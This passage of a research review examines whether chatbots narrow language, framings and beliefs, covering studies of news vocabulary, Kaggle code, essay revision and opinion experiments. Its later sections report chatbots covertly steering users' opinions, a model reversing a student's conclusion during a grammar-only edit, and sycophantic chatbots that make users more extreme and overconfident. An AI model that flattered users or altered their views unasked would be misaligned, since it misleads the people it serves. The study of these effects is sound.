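*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* found that changes in the use of words that AI overuses varied widely between languages, though it did not test for narrowing. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the 20 content words that GPT-4.1 mini overused most in each language became more common in the news in 26 languages and less common in eight. Their use rose by 15.1% on average, while the use of words that the model and people used about equally fell by 4.5%. German (+71%) and Romanian (+89%) had some of the largest increases, and Persian (−33%) and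 Japanese (−30%) had the largest falls.

All 34 changes, including the eight falls, were statistically significant, but significance is weak evidence here because almost any difference would be significant with billions of words of text. The falls are a reason for caution about the data, since chatbots are unlikely to have made the words they favour less common in Persian news. The collection's mix of news sites changes from year to year, and the collection doesn't record which site each sentence came from. If changes in the mix can lower the frequency of these words by a third in one language, they could also raise it in another. The average across languages is more convincing, because the mix is unlikely to have shifted in the same direction in most of them.

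The model also overused words with similar meanings across many languages, such as verbs meaning "emphasise" in 24 of the 34. This could push the world's news towards the same few ideas of what deserves emphasis, although the study states that its results do not show languages becoming more similar overall. The collection consists of shuffled single sentences, so researchers cannot use it to measure how much articles or journalists differ.

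### Rival explanations and the designs that test them

Random assignment rules out most rival explanations in the experiments, but researchers studying whole populations have to rule out each one separately. Four of these explanations seem especially important.

A forum's language can narrow because different people join, even if nobody changes how they write. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) found that people who first commented after December 2022 wrote 73% of all later comments in the conservative forums it studied and 42% in the liberal ones. The newcomers also wrote more alike.

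Following the same people over time addresses this problem. Among people who had posted at least five comments both before and after ChatGPT's release, the reanalysis found no significant change. Its title attributes the original finding to a change in comment length, which an earlier version of the analysis had wrongly counted as homogenisation. This method can still miss an effect if the people who rely most on chatbots are newcomers.

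The same objection applies to the abstracts in Sourati's study. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) counts about 975 papers on language processing in 2015 and over 8,700 in 2025. A field that grows ninefold will have many new authors, who may have had similar training.

**Topic shifts.** The same field also changed its subject. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), its main conference accepted 5 papers about large language models in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Abstracts about the same subject may naturally resemble one another in style as well as vocabulary, so researchers usually compare texts within a topic.

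*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) compares papers from the same journal and year. After ChatGPT's release, papers that showed signs of AI assistance moved slightly closer to the style of American papers. There was no such trend before the release, so a general change of topic is an unlikely explanation. But the study identifies AI assistance by keywords, so part of the similarity could come from selecting papers that share a vocabulary.

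Authors also choose whether to use AI. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) links AI use to seniority and country, so differences between assisted and unassisted papers could partly reflect who wrote them. Comparing each author's papers before and after the release would remove differences that stay constant, such as first language, but not the effect of gaining experience.

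**Moderation.** If a story forum starts deleting posts that look machine-written, the remaining stories may become more varied because repetitive AI text is gone, or less varied because moderators also delete human stories in an unusual style. A new minimum post length would also change most measures of vocabulary. Researchers can date such rule changes and check whether diversity changes abruptly at those dates instead of at ChatGPT's release. They can also analyse copies of posts saved before moderators acted, or compare the forum with similar ones whose rules did not change. Sourati's study includes no such check for its Reddit forum.

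Spelling checkers, machine translation and publishers' style guides were already making writing more uniform before 2022. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* trained classifiers to recognise authors' native languages from their research papers, and the classifiers' scores fell by 10 to 12 points over three periods. Most of the fall came between the first two periods, around when neural machine translation arrived in 2016. The further fall after chatbots appeared was smaller and not statistically significant.

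Sourati's team fitted the earlier trend, which is a partial answer because it assumes the trend would have continued in a straight line. Researchers can test that assumption by repeating the analysis with false release dates, or they can replace the straight line with a synthetic control, as the podcast study did.

A temporary loss of access can address several of these problems at once. Italy's government banned ChatGPT for about a month from 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. The same comparison would work for variety of language, because gradual trends and worldwide changes of topic should affect all three countries alike. If chatbots had narrowed AI-assisted text, variety in Italy should have risen during the ban and fallen again afterwards. But a month is probably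 too short to reveal a change in unaided language, and relatively few people regularly wrote with a chatbot in early 2023.

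## Testing whether framings and ideas narrow along with wording

Most of the population studies described so far measured vocabulary, phrasing or style. These studies can't show whether ideas have narrowed too, because people can word the same argument differently or use nearly the same words to make different arguments.

### One policy question in three framings

Suppose a city asks residents whether it should charge drivers to enter the centre, and receives these answers:

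| | Answer | Framing |
|---|---|---|
| A | The charge would cut traffic, so buses would run on time. | Journey times |
| B | The charge would cut traffic, so children would breathe cleaner air. | Health |
| C | The charge would cut traffic, but poorer drivers would lose out. | Fairness |
| D | Emptier roads let commuters get home sooner. | Journey times |

A and D are the only two that share a framing, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their words is 1 bit, the maximum, because they have no words in common. The divergence is 0.36 bits between A and B, and 0.45 bits between A and C.

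To measure framings directly, a researcher can define a list of frames and have at least two people assign each answer to one, without knowing which answers involved AI. Cohen's kappa shows how well the coders agree. The effective number of frames then comes from the shares of the frames, just as the effective number of words comes from the shares of the words:

| | Journey times | Health | Fairness | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of frames |
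|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chatbots | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.49 | 2.80 |
| After chatbots | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.92 | 1.89 |

All three frames still appear in this example, but variety across the population has fallen by about a third. The two periods need equal numbers of answers, because small samples tend to miss rare frames. Longer answers can use several frames. If a chatbot put all three equally into every letter, the effective number of frames would rise to its maximum of 3 even though every letter made the same case. A study of longer texts therefore also needs to report variety within each text.

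*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) similarly counted categories of feedback on student essays. Requests to elaborate made up 18% of people's comments and 28% of the models'. The models generally used the kinds of comment most common among people even more often than people did, and the rarer kinds less often.

A fixed list of frames suits a familiar issue, but for more open questions the researcher may not know the possible answers in advance. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) collected one-sentence hypotheses about puzzles such as why stars might be vanishing from the night sky. Three people independently sorted batches of 20 answers into groups by idea, without knowing how people or models had produced them. The researchers compared the number of groups with two automatic measures, one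 based on embeddings and the other on the share of two-word phrases that are distinct.

| Source of the answers | Distinct ideas per 20 answers | Diversity by embeddings (people alone = 1) | Distinct two-word phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 7.5 | 1.00 | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 1.8 | 0.33 | 44% |
| People using GPT-5.4's ideas | 7.7 | 0.98 | 86% |
| Ten models with varied personas | 7.2 | 0.95 | 91% |
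| People using those models' ideas | 8.5 | 1.05 | 89% |

Across the ten batches, the rank correlation with the human counts was 0.92 for embeddings and 0.39 for two-word phrases. Embeddings therefore seem much better than wording for counting ideas, at least when every answer is one sentence long.

### Programs that look alike but work differently

Wording is easier to separate from ideas in computer code than in prose, because two programs can use the same method with different names for everything, or different methods with the same names. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) used this separation to study 61,565 public submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best machine-learning program for a given task. The submissions date from 2019 to mid-2026.

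The most striking result concerns random seeds. A seed is a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable, and programmers generally treat the choice of number as unimportant. Many choose 42 as a joke, because it is the answer to life, the universe and everything in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 was about 42% when ChatGPT came out and 91.9% in May 2026. It had been rising by 0.3 percentage points a month before the release, and rose by about 1.2 points a month afterwards. (Burtch's text gives the later rate as 0.92, but in the regression that figure is the increase in the rate.)

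To compare whole programs, Burtch removed the comments, masked the seeds and represented each program in two ways. For wording, Burtch counted single terms and pairs of adjacent terms, giving more weight to those that few programs contain. For approach, Burtch used embeddings from a model trained to find code that does a particular job. A test on 25 artificial programs, which combined five methods with five naming styles, showed that the two measures respond to different things:

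| Pair of programs | Distance in wording | Distance in approach |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Burtch then measured the average distance between submissions to the same contest. A second measure, effective rank, estimates how many independent directions the submissions vary in. It converts the entropy of that variation into an effective number, as with words or frames. The table shows how the monthly trend in each measure changed after ChatGPT's release, with 95% intervals in brackets.

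| | Wording | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | −0.0017 (−0.0029 to −0.0005) | −0.0007 (−0.0021 to +0.0006) |
| Effective rank | −0.160 (−0.239 to −0.081) | +0.044 (−0.019 to +0.106) |

Wording converged on both measures (p = 0.005 for distance), but approach did not converge significantly on either. For average distance, the interval for approach includes −0.0017, the estimate for wording, so approaches could have converged just as fast. The evidence of a difference is stronger for effective rank, where the two intervals do not overlap.

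New participants do not seem to explain the result. Among people who had competed before ChatGPT, the distance in wording had fallen 0.032 by early 2026, while the distance in approach had hardly changed (−0.002).

A comparison between contests is less favourable to Burtch's conclusion. Burtch trained a classifier to recognise comments written by AI and used it to estimate the share of each contest's submissions that involved AI. When this share was ten percentage points higher, the distance in wording was 0.017 lower and the distance in approach was 0.009 lower, both statistically significant differences. Approaches may therefore have converged somewhat, but less than wording.

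### Do people converge only on what they delegate?

Burtch suggests that people converge on the choices they leave to the model. A contestant might tell a coding assistant which algorithm to use but not mention the seed or how to load the data, so the model uses its defaults for those. The results fit this explanation, since the names of variables and software libraries converged, as did commands for loading and plotting data, while commands that call machine-learning algorithms did not. The study did not observe prompts, so the explanation remains a plausible inference.

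If the same is true of prose, the effect will depend on what people ask for. A resident who asks a chatbot for a letter opposing the traffic charge has chosen a position but not a framing. If many residents did this, the framings of their letters could narrow while the balance of opinion stayed the same. Kaggle contestants also have a reason to try unusual approaches, because they compete for the best score. Residents writing to a council usually have no such reason, so they may delegate more of the argument.

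Abdulhai, White and colleagues suggest in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that a chatbot may change a writer's argument even when asked only to correct the grammar. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had drafted in 2021, then revised after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from correcting the grammar to improving the whole essay, so they could compare each AI revision with the student's own.

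The models replaced far more words than the students did. The divergence between a draft and its revision was typically 0.2 to 0.3 for students. When asked for a general revision, Claude Haiku averaged 0.48, and GPT-5 mini reached nearly three times the students' level. In a map of the embeddings, the students' revisions moved in many directions, while the models' revisions all moved in much the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar.

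This shared movement does not show that the arguments converged, because embeddings respond to style as well as content, and the models also made the prose more formal, cutting pronouns by 40% to 60% in general revisions. Specific examples are better evidence that the models changed the students' arguments. One student had concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages. But the researchers did not count such reversals, so it is unclear how common they are. The students also had no chance to reject the models' edits, and a careful writer would reject a change like this one.

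In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. About half of these used it extensively, while the rest wrote most or all of the text themselves. Another model then classified each essay's position. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people without access to AI. (This is a relative increase, not a rise of 68.9 percentage points.)

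Heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them as people who worked without AI. But participants chose how much to use the model, so this comparison is not randomised. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write for them. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, although it would dilute any effect of heavy use.

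The same study also compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review that a detector classed as human and one that it classed as AI-generated. The AI reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability, while the human reviews were 32% more likely to praise clarity. The average score was 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human reviews, a difference of 0.3 points, which is much less than the "full point" stated in the paper's abstract.

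Because each pair of reviews concerned the same paper, differences between papers cannot explain these results. The results are good evidence that reviewers who delegate their reviews also delegate some of the decision about what matters. They do not show that the range of criteria narrowed, because a shift from clarity to reproducibility could leave the effective number of criteria unchanged.

The two lines of evidence are compatible if delegation is only part of the explanation. A model fills in what its user left open, but it may also change what the user had already decided. Programmers would often notice if an assistant replaced their algorithm, because the program's score might change, but writers have no comparable test for whether a conclusion has shifted slightly.

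### Better stories that were more alike

In the best-known early experiment on ideas, *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote short stories, some alone and some with story ideas from a model. Readers found the stories written with AI more creative and enjoyable, but these stories were also more similar to each other, according to the summary in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). The review calls this a social dilemma because each writer gains from using AI while the group loses novelty.

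Later studies have mostly found the same. The meta-analysis *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found that working with AI reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. But the 28 studies also covered other questions, such as how creative AI is on its own, so the diversity figure may come from only some of them.

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) partially replicated Doshi and Hauser's design, using ideas from a range of AI personas, and found no significant increase in similarity. The personas may have preserved variety, but a non-significant result does not show that similarity stayed the same.

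In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared 200 product ideas from business students with 200 from GPT-4. Potential customers were more willing to buy GPT-4's products, which made up 35 of the top 40. But GPT-4's ideas were more alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.41 to 0.43, compared with 0.22 for the students' ideas. The researchers also found that AI ideas were more alike in four datasets from other studies.

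Many of the newer models they tested did better. The students' ideas scored 0.773 for diversity, compared with 0.585 for GPT-4 and 0.756 for GPT-4 Turbo. A pool of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763, which was not significantly different from the students' score. But OpenAI's o3-mini scored only 0.495, largely because it kept proposing desk organisers. Results from 2023 may overstate how much today's models narrow ideas, though a newer model is not necessarily more varied. These comparisons also cover only ideas that models produced alone, so they don't measure what people do with the models' suggestions.

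Nguyen and colleagues tested several ways of dividing the work of producing hypotheses and short stories between people and a model. Diversity was lower when people supplied the ideas and the model wrote the text than when the roles were reversed. People who wrote from the model's ideas produced more diverse hypotheses than people working alone, and only slightly less diverse stories.

This result does not fit easily with a simple version of the delegation explanation, under which handing over the ideas should narrow them most. It also differs from Dong and Yakura's finding that a model's ideas made people's metaphors more alike. The difference may be that this model offered several ideas of three to five words each, so people still had to choose among them and develop one or more. A complete suggestion might leave less room for this. Participants in the main experiment could also ask for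 more ideas, but variety held up in the smaller test where they could not.

The loss of variety also depends on how many people use AI. If x is the share of people who do, Nguyen and colleagues write the population's diversity as:

D(x) = (1 − x)² × Dₕ + x² × Dₐ + 2x(1 − x) × Dₘ

Here Dₕ is the average difference between two unaided answers, Dₐ between two answers produced with AI, and Dₘ between one of each. When half of the population uses AI, only a quarter of all pairs consist of two AI answers. In an experiment where participants could accept GPT-5.4's hypotheses unchanged, half of them did, and diversity was 84% of the unaided level. GPT-5.4's answers alone had about 33% of the unaided diversity. With half of the participants accepting its hypotheses, only about a quarter of the loss expected at full adoption had appeared. A population study done while few people use AI could therefore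 find almost no loss of diversity, and extending its trend in a straight line would underestimate the later decline.

Few experiments test whether ideas stay narrow after people stop using AI. Nguyen and colleagues cite one, *Creative Scar without Generative AI* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026), in which the homogenisation persisted. A lasting effect would be more serious than similarity in text that a model helped to write.

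### When embeddings hide or create similarity

Nearly all of these results rely on embeddings, which *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes as capturing a mixture of meaning and style. That paper uses a set of measures chosen in advance instead of just one.

Style can exaggerate a difference in ideas. The students' product ideas contained rhetorical questions, exclamations and personal anecdotes, while GPT-4 wrote all of its ideas in the style of a catalogue. When Terwiesch and colleagues had another model rewrite every idea in that style, 80% to 90% of the gap in similarity remained, so most of the gap seems to come from the ideas themselves.

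Superficial variety can also hide part of the difference between models and people. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* found that models' comments on student essays were 27% to 50% more similar to one another than people's comments were. When the researchers masked superficial variation, the gap widened to 48% to 59%.

Using separate embeddings for style and meaning can help test whether ideas narrow along with wording. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays written by people with a similar number written by models. The average distance in style was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models, but the average distances in meaning were almost identical, at 0.825 and 0.824. This resembles Burtch's result for code. However, the essays covered a range of set topics. If the averages include pairs of essays on different topics, the differences between topics could hide a narrowing of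 the arguments within each topic.

Embeddings are also less reliable for long texts than the test with one-sentence hypotheses suggests. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how similar 90 pairs of chatbot answers were in meaning. The ratings correlated at 0.42 with the similarity of whole-answer embeddings and at 0.61 with a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence. Two answers to the same question can have similar embeddings because they share a subject, even if they make different points about it.

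Text length alone can create a trend in measured similarity. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and measured their average similarity at each length. With one embedding model, DeBERTa, the average rose from 0.904 for the first 10 words to 0.968 for the first 150. This increase is eight times the apparent homogenisation that an earlier study by Liu reported on the same forums. A second model was also sensitive to length, while a third was nearly unaffected.

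A simple way to check whether text length could explain a trend is to replace every text with a random one of about the same length and repeat the analysis. If the trend persists, length can explain it. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, this check fully reproduced an apparent homogenisation after ChatGPT's release, because the answers had grown longer. Chatbots often make writing longer, so the effect of length could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI on ideas. Comparing only texts of similar length largely avoids this error.

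Embeddings of unrelated texts often point in similar directions, so researchers commonly subtract the average embedding from each text's embedding and rescale the results to the same length. This correction can hide real narrowing. If AI halved every story's distance from the average, the rescaling would undo the change. Liu and Shu found that the correction can even reverse a real effect in Doshi and Hauser's data.

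Burtch used the same rescaling correction when measuring average distance, which is another reason for caution about the lack of convergence in approach. Effective rank does not involve the correction, but it depends only on how the variation is divided among directions, so it would stay the same if every program moved halfway towards the average for its contest. A useful further test would be to compare average distances without the correction among programs of similar length.

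Finally, embeddings can miss disagreement. One resident might support the traffic charge because it would speed up the buses, and another might oppose it because it would slow them down. Their letters would share a subject, a framing and most of their words. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) treats such pairs as the hardest for a search system to tell apart, and *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) warns that existing methods often confuse similarity in argument with other similarities in language. Coders should therefore record each letter's position separately from its framing.

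## Testing whether users' beliefs converge

Homogenisation requires people's answers to become more alike, so a chatbot can persuade people without homogenising them. For example, it could persuade every resident of a city to support a traffic charge slightly more without making their opinions any less varied. Many experiments on chatbots and opinion focus on the average change, which doesn't show whether opinions converged. Counting the ways people frame an issue doesn't show this either, because people who frame it the same way can still disagree.

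### Measuring the spread of beliefs

Suppose six residents rate their support for the charge from 0 to 10. Three cyclists answer 6, 7 and 8, and three motorists answer 2, 3 and 4.

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how spread out the answers are. Here it is 2.16 points. The gap between the two groups' averages is 4 points.

Answers are two-peaked if they cluster around two positions with few in between. One common measure of this is the bimodality coefficient:

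(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Skewness measures how lopsided the answers are, and kurtosis measures how much of their variation comes from answers far from the average. The coefficient is 1 if people give only two different answers, about 0.56 if they spread evenly over the scale, and 0.33 if the answers follow a bell curve. A lopsided distribution with one peak can also score highly, so a researcher should plot the answers as well.

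| | Average | Standard deviation | Gap between groups | Bimodality coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 2.16 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Everyone moves up one point | 6 | 2.16 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 7 | 6 | 1.08 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Everyone moves one point away from 5 | 5 | 3.11 | 6 | 0.79 |
| Each group settles on its own average | 5 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |

The average rises from 5 to 6 whether everyone moves up one point or moves halfway towards a chatbot that favours 7, but only the second change makes the residents more alike. If everyone adopts their group's average, the differences within groups disappear, but the overall standard deviation hardly falls and the gap between the groups' averages stays the same.

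The effect of persuasion on spread depends on who moves:

new variance = old variance + variance of the shifts + 2 × covariance of starting answers and shifts

If everyone shifts by the same amount, the last two terms are zero and the spread stays the same. If some people are more persuadable than others, for reasons unrelated to their starting views, the spread grows. It shrinks only if people who start low move up more than people who start high, by enough to outweigh the variation in how much people shift. The limits of the scale can create this pattern artificially, because someone who already answers 10 can't move up.

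Beliefs can also narrow across issues. Suppose half of the residents support the traffic charge, half support a new runway, and the two opinions are unrelated. All four combinations of views are equally common. If everyone who supports the charge comes to oppose the runway, and everyone who opposes the charge comes to support the runway, only two combinations remain, although opinion on each issue is still evenly split. The correlation between people's answers on different issues measures this narrowing, so an experiment that asks each person about only one issue can't detect it.

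### Writing assistants with an opinion

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of whether a writing assistant can change what people think about a public issue. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

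People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side in any given sentence as people without one. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, both small effects. Haste doesn't fully explain the change in the posts, because people who spent four to six minutes writing also leaned towards the assistant's side.

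The researchers didn't ask for people's opinions before the task, so they inferred the shift by comparing the groups. They also chose a topic on which few people have firm views and made the assistants strongly one-sided. The results are therefore better evidence of how much a biased assistant could shift opinions than of how much an ordinary one does.

A later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, addressed some of these limitations. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those whose assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to its view on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The shift also occurred among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading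 the same arguments as a list had a smaller effect, so the arguments alone don't seem to explain all of the change.

The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its view, while those without one did not.

Most people did not notice the bias. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Neither warning people about the bias before they wrote nor telling them afterwards reduced the shift.

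A more pointed warning may work better. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them to accept the consensus among academic economists. It was less persuasive to those who had first read that its training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. People may discount a source more readily if it seems aligned with their opponents or if they know it is trying to persuade them, and an assistant that completes their sentences gives them less reason to do so.

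Chatbots can also influence opinion without being instructed to. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events affected people's social and political opinions.

These experiments are strong evidence that assistants persuade users, but weak evidence that users' views converge. In Jakesch's survey, the people who wrote alone split almost evenly among "good", "not good" and undecided, which gives 3.00 effective answers. If everyone had used the favourable assistant, and the 55% who did not answer "good" had split evenly between the other two answers, the number would have fallen only to 2.91. Users of the two assistants ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart, so a population divided between them would become slightly more varied.

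A shared assistant narrows opinion if it moves users who disagree with it more than users who agree. Jakesch and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this happens, because they found that people who probably disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. But *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment that suggests the opposite. People judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in 33% of the trials in which the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% of those in which it agreed. If political opinions changed in the same way, a shared chatbot would narrow them quickly. But people probably care less about being right about faces than about the death penalty, so they may change their answers about faces more easily.

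### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that beliefs could narrow over a longer period because chatbots learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people, and then learn from the people they have influenced.

In one mathematical model, a chatbot and its users try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes private observations that are noisy but correct on average. The chatbot combines the users' beliefs and reports the result to everyone. The users treat this report as independent evidence, although it already contains their earlier beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence twice, become too confident, and pass this confidence back to the chatbot.

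The outcome depends on one product:

number of users × chatbot's trust in users × users' trust in chatbot

Trust of 1 means counting the other side's stated confidence in full, and trust of 0.1 means counting it at a tenth. Each time borrowed confidence passes from the users to the chatbot and back, it is multiplied by the product of the number of users and the two trust values. With 100 users and trust of 0.05 in both directions, the product is 0.25, so borrowed confidence fades and everyone eventually finds the true value. With trust of 0.2 in both directions, the product is 4. Borrowed confidence then grows exponentially and outweighs any new observations, so everyone becomes certain of a wrong answer.

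The product could still be 1 or less for real chatbots, even though they have many millions of users. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give less weight to each individual's opinion in a larger group.

The model is more informative about error than about variety. All the users estimate the same quantity from unbiased observations, so they end up agreeing even when the product is below 1. The feedback loop determines whether the answer they agree on is true. On questions of value, such as whether a traffic charge is fair, there may be no true answer, and the model doesn't show whether a chatbot would make people's views converge.

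The researchers also used GPT-4.1 Nano to simulate 100 people debating four topics from an online forum. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority that had read all their opinions. In the run about the legacy of Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the late US Supreme Court justice, the distribution of opinions began with two peaks and had only one after 200 rounds. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on each topic converged near a single value, either 0.1 or 0.9. Views therefore became both more extreme and less varied, so measuring only extremity would have made them look increasingly polarised. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, both of which made convergence more likely.

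### Concepts in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by analysing WildChat, a record of how 167,062 people used a ChatGPT mirror site over a year. They removed messages that seemed to come from other software, extracted the concepts people mentioned, and arranged them in a tree with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

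For any two concepts, they found the smallest branch that contains both. "Abortion" and "contraception" might share a small branch, while "abortion" and "tariffs" might share only a very large one. The diversity of a set of messages is:

1 − log(average of S/s) / log S

Here S is the number of concepts in the whole tree, s is the number in the smallest branch shared by two randomly chosen concepts, and the average covers all such pairs. The score is 1 if no pair shares a branch smaller than the whole tree, and 0 if everyone mentions the same concept. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, the score is 0.5 if every pair's smallest shared branch has 100 concepts.

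The score is very sensitive to repetition. It would also be about 0.5 if 99% of pairs were completely unrelated and the other 1% were the same concept twice. A brief surge of interest in one news story could therefore lower the score sharply, even if the rest of the conversation stayed as varied as before.

Over the year, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. The clearer result is that, on the main measure, the trend in diversity turned significantly downwards on all three dates when the site switched to an updated model. Qiu and colleagues' method tests for a change in the trend's slope, not for the sudden drops they describe. The other measures gave mixed results for the last update to GPT-3.5-turbo.

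The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, which reduces the risk that the change came from different people joining the site. After updates, diversity fell on all six versions of the measure, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall on the main version was not one of them (p = 0.07).

This is weak evidence for the feedback loop. An updated model differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. For example, it may be better at some tasks and so attract different questions. Three dates are also too few to rule out coincidence. The researchers say they do not know why diversity fell.

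A fall in the measure is even weaker evidence that beliefs converged, because it records what people mention, not what they think. If an opponent and a supporter of abortion rights used to discuss different subjects and now both discuss abortion, the measure would fall even though they disagree as much as before.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

A chatbot that flatters its users or adapts to their opinions could instead make their beliefs diverge, by giving each user a private echo chamber. In the formal model of writing style described earlier, personalised chatbots could preserve the differences between people but not increase them. Flattery could increase them, because it rewards people for moving further in the direction they already lean.

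In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) ran an early test of this idea using AI search. They asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, sanctuary cities or student debt and then write a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine, and the rest used a chatbot based on GPT-4. Both tools drew on the same balanced set of documents.

The researchers counted the queries that leaned towards each person's existing view and subtracted those that leaned the other way. The difference was 1% of all queries for the search engine and 15% to 16% for the chatbot. People seem to reveal more of their opinions when they write in full sentences. Participants' attitudes did not change significantly with either system, and both groups wrote equally one-sided essays. But chatbot users had a stronger preference than search engine users for an article that supported their view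 over one that opposed it.

In a second experiment, with 223 people, the chatbot was neutral, agreed with the user, or disagreed. The neutral group came from the first experiment.

| | Agrees with user | Neutral | Disagrees with user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess of queries supporting the user's view | 43% | 16% | 12% |
| Shift further towards the user's own side (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
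| Excess of essay sentences supporting the user's view | 52% | 35% | 16% |

The agreeable chatbot strongly affected what people asked. Its effect on their attitudes was small, and the difference from the neutral chatbot was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). If each side of a debate moved 0.27 points away from the other, the gap between them would grow by about half a point. The disagreeable chatbot made people's essays more balanced but did little to change their queries or attitudes.

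Larger experiments have since found clearer effects on attitudes. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the flattering chatbots and considered them unbiased. The topics included gun control, abortion and immigration, and the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*).

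The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts from those of validation. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain participants' views were, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A developer that removed the validation but left the one-sided facts might therefore do little to prevent polarisation.

The researchers had told the chatbots in these conditions to flatter, so the effect may differ in size in ordinary use. But ordinary chatbots also flatter to some extent. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That study concerns personal conduct, and a chatbot that takes the user's side in a quarrel with a friend may be less likely to agree with the user about abortion.

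Chatbots can also change position during a conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated with a chatbot that disagreed with them. The average gap between their opinions and the chatbot's fell from 3.46 to 1.71 points, mostly because the chatbot changed its position. The people's own opinions barely changed, so the narrower gap was not a sign that the chatbot had persuaded them.

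### Movement towards moderate views

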